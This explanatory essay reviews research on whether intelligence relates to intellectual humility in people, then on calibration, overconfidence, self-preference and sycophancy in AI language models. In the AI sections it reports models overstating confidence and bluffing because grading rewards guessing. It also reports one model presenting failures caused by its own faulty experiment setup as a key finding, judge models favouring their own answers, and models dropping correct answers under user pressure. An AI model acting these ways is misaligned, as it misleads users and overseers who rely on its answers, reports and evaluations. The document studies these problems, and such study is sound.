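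This limits how well intelligence could predict humble behaviour. If intelligence had a correlation of 0.30 with how humble people typically are, and typical humility accounted for 26% of the variation in behaviour, the correlation between intelligence and humility in a single disagreement would be at most 0.30 × √0.26 = 0.15. A study that observes people once could easily miss a correlation that small, even if more intelligent people are somewhat humbler in general.

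The method still relies on what people remember and admit. Gus may sincerely recall listening carefully when he was only waiting to speak. Encouragingly, though, scores were unrelated to the tendency to give flattering answers (r = −0.01). They correlated at only 0.28 with Leary's scale, so people's general descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to how they say they behaved last week.

### More knowledge but no more ability

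*Links between intellectual humility and acquiring knowledge* (Krumrei-Mancuso, Haggard and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence against a link between intelligence and intellectual humility. In five studies with 1,189 people, intellectually humbler people did no better on tests of cognitive ability, and their college grades were slightly lower. But they had more general knowledge and were less likely to claim knowledge they did not have.

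In Krumrei-Mancuso's summary, humility is related to crystallized but not fluid intelligence (reported in Dolan, 2019, *Intellectually humble people tend to possess more knowledge, study finds*). That would make sense if humble people learn more because they realise they have something to learn. In the same studies, humbler people were more curious, enjoyed hard thinking more, and were keener to learn for its own sake.

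The contrast between knowledge and ability is less clear than it sounds, because the ability tests covered vocabulary and arithmetic as well as reasoning and spatial skill, so they did not measure fluid intelligence alone. The studies also used different humility questionnaires. *People with greater intellectual humility have superior general knowledge* (Jarrett, 2019) reports that the link with knowledge came from 604 adults who completed the 22-statement scale. The lower grades came from students who completed a shorter questionnaire about being a know-it-all and being open to learning from others. If the questionnaires measure different things, humility could appear to be related to knowledge but not ability even if it had the same relation to both kinds of intelligence.

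The direction of causation is also unclear. Knowing more could make people humbler, because someone who has read three books on the French Revolution has a better idea of how much she hasn't read. Jarrett points out that nobody had followed people over time to see whether knowledge or humility comes first.

### Whether humility is accuracy or modesty

Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues also found that humbler people underestimated their cognitive ability. Westbrook distinguishes two aspects of humility that philosophers and psychologists have emphasised: accuracy about one's limits, and modesty. If humility is accuracy, humble people's estimates of their ability should be closest to their real scores, but if it is modesty, their estimates should be low whatever their scores.

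Underestimating one's own ability looks like modesty, but it doesn't show better self-knowledge than overestimating it by the same amount. A woman who scores at the 80th percentile and believes she is at the 60th has made as large a mistake as one who places herself 20 percentile points too high.

However, Dolan describes the result as less humble people overestimating their ability. Both descriptions would fit a negative correlation between humility and overestimation, and which is right depends on how accurately the average person rates their own ability. Suppose people with high humility scores rate themselves 10 points lower, relative to their real ability, than average people do. They would be accurate if the average person overestimates by 10 points, but 10 points too low if the average person is accurate.

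The correlation may also arise partly because the two measures overlap. People scored lower on that study's humility questionnaire if they agreed that "My intellectual ideas are usually superior to others' ideas", and anyone who agrees with that will probably also rate their own ability highly.

The overclaiming result suggests that humility reflects accuracy instead, because humble people were right not to claim knowledge of things that do not exist. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues suggest that the results differ because each questionnaire measures a different aspect of humility. A high score may therefore reflect accuracy on one scale and modesty on another.

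### Studies that find a link with intelligence

*The psychological roots of intellectual humility* (Zmigrod et al., 2019) found that more intelligent people were humbler. Bowes describes the study's correlation between humility and scores on Raven's matrices as moderate. The study also measured cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a new rule or way of thinking when the old one stops working. It found that the effect of intelligence on humility depended on how flexible people were, and vice versa.

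According to a popular article by Expert Editor, either quality was sufficient for humility. The table illustrates such a pattern with invented humility scores.

| | Low flexibility | High flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 4 | 6 |
| High intelligence | 6 | 6 |

Among inflexible people, the more intelligent score two points higher on intellectual humility, but intelligence makes no difference among flexible people. One explanation is that either intelligence or flexibility is enough for people to discover that they may be wrong. Intelligent people can work out that their evidence is weak, and flexible people can easily imagine seeing the matter differently.

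An interaction like this could lead studies to different results. If half the people in a sample are flexible, the more intelligent will score one point higher on average. If 90% are flexible, the difference shrinks to 0.2 points, which most studies would not detect. But the questionnaire could also produce the same pattern. If most people agree with humble-sounding statements, people who are either intelligent or flexible may already score near the top, leaving little room for people who are both to score higher.

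Bowes's larger sample suggests a weak but real link. General intelligence correlated at 0.23 with Leary's scale and 0.22 with Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's. Its correlations with the other three scales ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and all but the lowest were statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.22, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 57% chance of being above average in reported humility.

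The link with actively open-minded thinking is stronger. In *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a correlation of 0.43 among 670 people, which raises that chance to 64%. Participants only rated their agreement with statements, for example about whether to hold on to important beliefs when the evidence goes against them. More intelligent people could be better at recognising good standards of thinking without following them more often, so the paper's conclusion that people with higher IQs are substantially more prone to think this way goes further than the evidence. Erceg and colleagues also report that other studies have found small to medium correlations.

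The broader personality trait of openness to experience, which includes curiosity and an interest in art, is more weakly related to intelligence, with a correlation of 0.20 in a meta-analysis by Jeromy Anglim and colleagues. Openness also less closely matches humility, since a person can love new ideas and still be sure that all of her own are right. In *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, answers about actively open-minded thinking grouped with two parts of Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale, willingness to revise one's views and lack of intellectual overconfidence. This group was distinct from general openness, so Erceg and colleagues' result is probably more relevant to humility.

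### Why the results disagree

| What people reported | Measure of intelligence | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Not being a know-it-all, and openness to learning from others (Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues) | Vocabulary, arithmetic, reasoning and spatial tests | None |
| Accepting that one may be wrong, on Leary's scale (Bowes) | Short test of general intelligence | 0.23 |
| Humility on Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale (Bowes) | The same test | 0.22 |
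| Actively open-minded thinking (Erceg and colleagues) | IQ | 0.43 |

The wording of the statements may explain much of this. A student who comes top of every class may be right to agree that her ideas are usually better than other people's, but agreeing will lower her humility score. Jarrett similarly suggests that humbler students had lower grades because those with high marks had good reason to think well of their own intellect. A questionnaire with many such statements could hide a real link between humility and intelligence, or even reverse it.

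Statements about changing one's mind may have the opposite bias. Intelligent people tend to get more education, where people learn that they ought to revise their views when the evidence changes. They may therefore agree with such statements more readily even if they behave no differently. Neither kind of statement is a reliable way to compare the intellectual humility of people who differ in intelligence.

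The division between the metacognitive and interpersonal parts of intellectual humility explains less than one might expect. Leary's scale covers mainly the metacognitive part and Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's covers both, yet the two scales had almost the same correlation with intelligence in Bowes's sample. Differences within a scale can be as important as differences between scales. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* introduced a questionnaire with four subscales. Open-mindedness was the best predictor of overclaiming, while modesty was more closely related to narcissism. When the subscales are added together, two very different people can get the same score.

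The evidence best supports a small positive link between intelligence and saying that one is willing to be wrong. It gives little reason to think that intelligent people are more modest. Articles that disagree about whether intelligent people are humbler may therefore each be right about what they measured.

### Whether humility scores predict behaviour

If the questionnaires measured only self-image, their scores would not predict what people do. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, had 246 people judge the truth of 60 news headlines, half of which were true. After each judgment, participants chose whether to report or withhold it, which showed how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

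This design separates insight from caution. Someone with no insight could avoid falling for fake headlines by calling every headline false, or avoid reporting mistakes by withholding every answer. People with higher humility scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones and at choosing which judgments to report, and they were no more inclined to call headlines false in general.

The result conflicts with Costello and colleagues' 2023 finding that humility questionnaires do not predict metacognitive skill. The studies may disagree because they used different tasks. People who follow the news could be better at judging both the headlines and their own answers.

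*Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) combined results from 27 papers covering 33,814 people. The table gives the average correlations with humility.

| Outcome | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Believing misinformation | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.12 |
| Intending to act against misinformation, for example by checking claims | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
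| Actually doing such things | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

Bowes and Fazio had thought humility's links with intentions and behaviour might be weaker than its link with beliefs, so the 0.30 is surprising. But some of the behaviour was taking precautions against COVID-19, which may reflect conscientiousness as much as humility. In Bowes's earlier sample, conscientious people scored higher on all five humility scales (r = 0.33 to 0.50). The links were also stronger for broad humility scales than for narrow ones, perhaps because respect for other people matters, or because broad scales tend to be longer and therefore more reliable.

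Intelligence might explain some of these links, since intelligent people may both score higher on humility and spot falsehoods more easily. If intelligence correlated at 0.20 with humility and −0.30 with belief in misinformation, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.20 × −0.30 = −0.06 between the two, or 40% of the −0.15. Intelligence can explain more of the link between humility and performance on reasoning tasks. In Bowes's sample, people who scored higher on Leary's scale did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test (r = 0.16), but this link almost disappeared once she controlled for intelligence.

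### Political bias and changing one's mind

Humility also seems to predict less myside bias, though intelligence generally does not. *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study of 975 people by Bowes and colleagues. Participants judged whether a Democrat and a Republican who had each reversed a position were guilty of "flip-flopping". They also chose which of two students should win a $30,000 scholarship, where the student from the opposing party had better grades. Humbler people judged the two politicians more similarly and were more likely to choose the student with better grades. The link held even for people with strong political convictions, though the study did not recruit extremists.

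However, participants rated politicians from both parties, so anyone who wanted to look fair could see that the two ratings ought to match. In many studies that found no link between intelligence and myside bias, people saw only one version of a question or got no hint that they should be even-handed. Humble people may be fairer than others only when they can see that a question calls for fairness. This could also help explain why Hubeny and colleagues found no reliable link between humility and myside bias, and why Han and colleagues found more of it among people with humble and open-minded traits.

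Cardiff University's *Intellectual humility* reports a study by Krumrei-Mancuso in which humbler people were less likely to change their attitude. She suggests that they had already sought out and thought about more information, so they needed better reasons to change their minds. This is plausible, but the result could also come from stubborn people who think of themselves as open-minded. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the new arguments to distinguish these explanations, and check whether good arguments persuade humbler people more than bad ones do.

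### Humility and overconfidence

Intellectual humility has weak and inconsistent links to overconfidence. It should be one of the best predictors, because one part of Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's humility scale is meant to measure a lack of overconfidence. Bowes had people take a reasoning test and a trivia quiz, then estimate how many questions they had got right, how sure they were and how they ranked against others. Across the five humility scales, the correlations with overconfidence ranged from −0.14 to 0.12.

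The highest of them shows how hard such results are to interpret. People who scored higher on Leary's scale gave higher estimates of their score on the reasoning test, but they also did better on it. Their higher estimates could reflect overconfidence or, as Bowes suggests, an accurate sense of how well they did.

Comparing people's estimates with their actual scores was also inconclusive. The least humble quarter on Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale overestimated their reasoning scores, but their overestimates on the trivia quiz were not statistically significant. Humbler people significantly underestimated their trivia scores but not their reasoning scores. On Leary's scale, no group's estimates differed significantly from its actual scores on either test.

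Part of the problem is that overconfidence varies so much from task to task, in the work of Li, Hale and Moore, that no personality questionnaire could predict it well on a single quiz. A questionnaire about beliefs in general may also be poorly suited to predicting how people judge their own performance on a particular task. Someone can accept that her politics may be mistaken and still be far too sure that she got the last puzzle right.

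## Whether AI models become better calibrated as they become more capable

Researchers can test the calibration of a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without relying on questionnaires about humility. They can ask it hundreds of questions and compare its confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right. Larger models usually score better than smaller ones on these tests, but this is partly because they get more answers right. Even very capable models can be badly overconfident about hard problems.

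### Three places to look for a model's confidence

A language model writes text one piece at a time, such as a word or a symbol, after assigning a probability to every possible next piece. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter B can serve as its confidence in answer B. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or tell it that it may answer "I don't know" and see how often it does.

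These measures can give different results. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.6. If someone asks how sure it is, it may write "95%", because it generates that number as text and nothing forces the number to match the 0.6. The model may also answer every question, even when allowed to decline, because its training never rewarded declining.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity carries well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right. But the pattern that carries this information is almost unrelated to the pattern behind the confidence percentage a model states, with a similarity below 0.04, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adjusting the stated percentage to match the internal signal substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested. At least some overconfidence therefore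 seems to arise when a model reports its confidence. However, researchers usually find such signals by fitting them to answers already marked right or wrong, so a signal's existence doesn't show that the model uses it.

Companies often hide their best models' internal probabilities, so most recent comparisons use the confidence percentages that models state. These percentages can be almost useless in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chatbot models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

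### How training changes calibration

Early language models could be accurate without being well calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found this for T5, a Google model that beat GPT-3 on some sets of questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration depended on the format of the questions and improved when the model first saw a few worked examples.

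OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that later training could worsen a model's calibration. After pretraining, the initial stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy. The match was much less close after the further training that turned it into a helpful chatbot.

Pretraining may help explain models' calibration. A model learns to predict text and receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. If answer B is right 60% of the time and answer C 40%, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

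Later training often rewards right answers instead. If B is right 60% of the time and C is right 40% of the time, a model that chooses them at those rates is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but it would be right 60% of the time if it always chose B. People make the same mistake when they guess red 70% of the time because 70% of the cards are red. The reward corrects this mistake by pushing the model's probability of choosing B towards 1, but B is no more likely to be right than before, so the model's probabilities no longer express its uncertainty.

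*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research that fits this account. Xie and colleagues found that training a model to imitate text tends to produce calibrated confidence, whereas several methods that optimise for a reward produce overconfidence. But a 2023 study found that, after training on human feedback, the percentages a model states can be better calibrated than its internal probabilities, though they still tend to be too high. A finding about one kind of confidence may therefore not apply to another.

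### People and chatbots on the same tasks

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. In two, participants predicted the winners of American football games and of the Oscars. In the other three, they guessed what quick sketches showed, answered trivia questions that were hard to look up, and answered questions about an unnamed university using data that wasn't online.

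In those last three tasks, participants predicted their score after a few practice questions, then estimated it again after finishing. Nobody told them how they had done in the main round, so they could improve their estimates only by learning from the experience of answering the questions. The table gives the average number of right answers and average estimates.

| | Right answers | Predicted before | Estimated after |
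|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| **University questions (30)** | | | |
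| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini recognised, on average, fewer than one of 20 sketches, then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Before the task, ChatGPT predicted its score more accurately than people predicted theirs, with an average error of 1.5 sketches against 3.0. When they estimated their scores after the task, ChatGPT's error rose to 3.7, while people's fell to 2.4. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard an answer was to find, and that chatbots have no such experience to use.

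This contrast has exceptions. Haiku's estimates improved both times it took part. People's estimates did not improve on the trivia questions, where they ended up expecting to do worse than chance. Chatbots' overall estimates had smaller errors than people's in 13 comparisons, similar errors in 4 and larger errors in 7. For discrimination, chatbots did better in 10 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. Repeated conversations with one chatbot resemble each other more than answers from different people do, so some of these differences are less certain than the statistical tests imply.

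Sonnet, the most accurate chatbot, also made the smallest errors in judging its own performance on both the trivia and the university questions, but this may not mean that more capable models judge themselves better. After the trivia questions, Gemini gave a higher estimate of its score than Sonnet did, although it had answered six fewer questions correctly. Sonnet's estimate was closer to the truth partly because its score was higher. On the university questions, Sonnet's area under the type 2 ROC curve was only 0.52, so its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. These chatbots date from 2023 to early 2025 and are long out of date, but it is also hard in newer studies to separate how much a model knows from how well it judges what it knows.

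### Larger and newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 15 models. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave its confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

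Within each generation, the larger model always had a better (lower) Brier score than the smaller one. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. More reasoning also helped up to a point. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high. But newer models weren't always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent and had the worst score of all. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

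One way to separate knowledge from judgement in these scores is to calculate what each participant would have scored by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. Any improvement on that baseline equals the gain from discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, minus the loss from poor calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

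| | Accuracy | Score with the same confidence every time | Actual Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.103 |

The two Brier scores are nearly the same, but the volunteer gained much more from judging which answers to trust. (The volunteer's reported results for the four types of question average 66%, not 70.5%, but using the lower figure would widen this gap.) One person is too few to represent people in general, but the comparison shows that the most accurate model in the study owed its good score more to its accuracy than to judging which answers to trust.

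Part of the calibration error may also be underconfidence. On the supposedly unknowable questions, strong models tended to report 25% confidence, as if guessing at random, but they were right far more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best Brier score by a small margin, was underconfident on all four types of question.

Counting confident wrong answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the count can fall even if a model gets no better at recognising when it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure gives 40 confident wrong answers per 100 questions. If its successor is right 90% of the time and always claims the same confidence, it gives 10. Users are much safer with the newer model, but it is still equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

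### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Models become overconfident again on harder questions. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had faulty wording, 87 remained.

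| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model proved or disproved nine open conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But the probabilities it stated implied that it would settle about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Splitting the score by the bands in the table gives a calibration error of about 0.27, a resolution of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.09, so most of the score came from probabilities that were far too high.

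Its ranking of the problems was more useful. It had solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. The area under its type 2 ROC curve was 0.71. But with only nine successes, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9, and several of the solved problems had related proofs.

The study also leaves out every problem that the model rated below 50%. If the model's ratings contain random error, the list will include too many problems it overrated and too few it underrated. The study therefore can't show whether the model is overconfident about mathematics in general. It does show that a mathematician who picked problems from the list and trusted the model's percentages would have much less success than expected. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof.

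On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't even help identify which of its answers are more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six of the most advanced models available on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence had no relation to accuracy or was higher for wrong answers. Some models were reliably more confident than others, so a high percentage was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. On the blurred-image task, people also differed consistently in confidence when they had no idea how well they were doing. A short text may give models just as little basis for judging whether their guesses about the author's age are right.

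Overconfidence also appears in longer work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra could run the experiment but apparently didn't suspect its own setup, much like people who could easily do the algebra in the bat-and-ball problem but don't check their first answer.

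### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

One explanation for confident errors is that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined well-known tests of AI models and found that most give no credit for "I don't know". A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both get zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the best strategy under such grading is never to abstain. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

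Good calibration by itself doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model has no information about which of 100 years a village church was built in, so it gives each year a probability of 1%. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if the model has to name a year, it will be wrong 99% of the time. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argues more generally that we should expect models that predict text well to produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. The obvious solution is to let models decline to answer.

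Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers, and charge for wrong answers accordingly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect to gain from answering if

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

To make answering raise the expected score only when p is greater than a threshold t, the test should therefore set c = t / (1 − t). At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. Ordinary grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, which corresponds to t = 0.

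For example, of the three quiz players, Ana and Ben said 80% on every question, while Cara said 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Ordinary score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Ben answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Cara answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
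| Cara declines when she says 30% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

Ordinary grading penalizes Cara for admitting what she doesn't know, but under the new rule she scores higher than Ben. The new rule also exposes Ana's overconfidence. If she knew she was right only 60% of the time, she would decline every question and score 0.

This rule is closely related to the Brier score. Multiply the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. This doesn't change when it pays to answer. Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, for a model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Its average score is

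q − q²/2 if it is right, and −q²/2 if it is wrong.

These equal ½ − ½(1 − q)² and −½q², so apart from a fixed bonus of ½ for being right, the model loses points equal to half its squared error. A test that mixed thresholds evenly would therefore reward honest confidence as the Brier score does.

### Whether better grading would be enough

The rule makes honesty the best strategy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right, but it doesn't give a model that ability. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, it can only answer everything or decline everything, and neither is much use to someone who needs reliable answers to particular questions.

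Mistakes in grading also matter more when wrong answers are penalized. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that automatic grading can reject a valid answer because it is missing from the answer key. If this happens to 5% of right answers, a model facing a threshold of 0.75 should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 79%, so it would learn to be slightly too cautious. Kalai and colleagues mention that AI graders sometimes make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer that sounds good, which would teach a model to keep bluffing.

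Training models to reason better can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions, according to AbstentionBench, a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite. This would follow from the argument about grading if the training rewards only right answers, because a model is then never rewarded for abstaining.

Evidence is mixed on whether training can teach a model to report its confidence honestly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to train a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to state confidence that reflected how consistently it gave the same answer. The preregistered version failed, but a version revised afterwards did better. Adjusting stated confidence to match an internal signal has given a more encouraging result, but it requires access to the model's internals. Changing the tests may reduce the incentive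 to bluff without removing every other cause of overconfidence.

### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference, a model's bias towards its own answers, resembles myside bias in people. It can have practical consequences because developers often use one model to grade another's output. Counting how often a model prefers its own answer to a competitor's can overstate the bias, since a good model may have written the better answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier findings may partly reflect real differences in quality.

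Comparing how different judges rate the same answer avoids much of this problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did so for answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models did, even when the answer rarely came first. Hiding which model had written each answer barely reduced this preference. Models also favoured other answers from their own family by about as much, so the cause may be shared standards for a good answer more than recognition of their own work.

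Incompetence can look like self-preference too. A model that makes a mistake in a maths problem will probably repeat it when judging the answers, and so prefer its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used equally capable stand-ins to estimate how much of the preference comes from judges being unable to tell which answer is right. On a set of maths problems, correcting for this removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. For one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the preference fell from 31% to −5%. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still favoured their own answers by a statistically significant amount.

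It is therefore unclear whether more capable models are fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. The corrected maths results partly fit this, since the large Qwen2.5-72B kept a self-preference of 20% while the small Llama model lost its preference entirely. However, Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that models judging stories favoured their own family only slightly. Self-preference seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

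Asking several models for a verdict doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Even together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. After they read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on 5.8% when they read human ones. Some of those disagreements may have been justified, since conferences make mistakes. Still, when models with the same blind spot agree, they will look more certain without being more likely to be right.

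### Giving way to pressure

A model that readily admits mistakes may only be agreeing with the user, which developers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with humility because both involve admitting a mistake, but they differ in what made the model change its answer.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after every answer the user says, "I don't think that's right." If the model changes 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it will abandon 24 right answers and correct at most 6 wrong ones. Its accuracy will drop from 80% to 62% or less. Someone who counted only its 30 admissions of error might conclude that it was open-minded.

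Never giving way isn't ideal either, because a user's doubt can be evidence. Suppose users challenge 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that was 80% sure should then reduce its confidence to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%.

If the user only repeats the objection more forcefully, this adds little evidence, so the model's confidence should hardly change. In a test where the user challenges every answer, a challenge carries no information about whether the answer is wrong. Such a test could make a model look sycophantic for changing its answers when challenged, a habit that works reasonably well in real conversations. A fairer test would compare how often a model changes its answer after a good argument with how often it does so after insistence alone.

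Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor substitute for such tests. *The Self-Assessment* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, asked 23 models to rate themselves on several qualities, including how well they hold firm under pressure. The models that rated themselves firmest were not the ones that had held firm in the site's own tests. Five of the 23 also named the wrong company as their maker. Results from an automated news site are weak evidence, but asking people how humble they are has a similar problem.

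## What the human findings can and cannot say about AI

People often base their expectations of future AI on their beliefs about intelligent people. Some expect machines to become humbler as they become smarter. Others note that intelligent people are still biased and expect the same of intelligent machines.

The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More intelligent people judge their own knowledge better and admit more readily that they may be wrong.
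2. Their intelligence is what makes them do so.
3. A more capable AI model has more of whatever makes people intelligent.
4. Therefore, more capable models will be humbler.

The gloomy argument has the same structure:

1. More intelligent people favour their own side as much as anyone else and are no better at seeing their own biases.
2. The reason lies in the nature of intelligence and not in anything peculiar to people.
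3. A more capable AI model has more of whatever makes people intelligent.
4. Therefore, more capable models will be no less biased.

### Whether the premises hold for people

The two opening premises are both partly true because they describe different abilities. More intelligent people made better forecasts about world events and their own life spans, but on political and personal questions they favoured their own side about as much as others did. Neither result supports a conclusion about humility in general, even among people.

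Ability also helps too little for us to predict much about any single mind. If intelligence and forecasting accuracy correlate at 0.22 in the population, as they did among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, someone with an IQ of 145 still has about a one in four chance of forecasting worse than the average person. A company that builds one very powerful system needs information about that particular system rather than an average.

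The claims about causes are less certain. Dawson's genetic evidence suggests that intelligence, or something that accompanies it from early in life, improves people's forecasts of their own survival. But in Kruger and Dunning's experiment, ten minutes of training on a logic puzzle made students' self-estimates far more accurate, though it is unlikely to have changed their intelligence.

The pessimistic argument about AI depends partly on why intelligent people stay biased. Kahan thinks they agree with their friends to protect their friendships, which wouldn't apply to a model because it has no friendships to protect. Stanovich thinks people often fail to notice that a question calls for even-handedness, and a model could fail in the same way.

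### What carries over to machines

One claim about intelligence is that any highly intelligent mind must be humble, because it will be clever enough to see its own limits. A single clear counterexample refutes this claim, and people provide one. On all 15 issues that Stanovich and West examined, the more able group showed as much myside bias as the less able group. This counts against the claim even if machines differ from people, because the claim covers all minds. The claim could be narrowed to levels of intelligence that no person has reached, but then the human evidence could neither refute nor support it.

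Better reasoning does not always improve self-knowledge, but it can. The students who learned the logic rule were quick to recognise their earlier mistakes.

Psychologists' tests apply to AI better than their results do. Measures that separate how much someone knows from how well they judge their own knowledge work on anything that gives answers and states its confidence. Some tests, such as those that compare answers to two versions of a question, work better on AI models than on people. Showing one person both versions reveals what is being tested, but a model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it both versions as often as they like.

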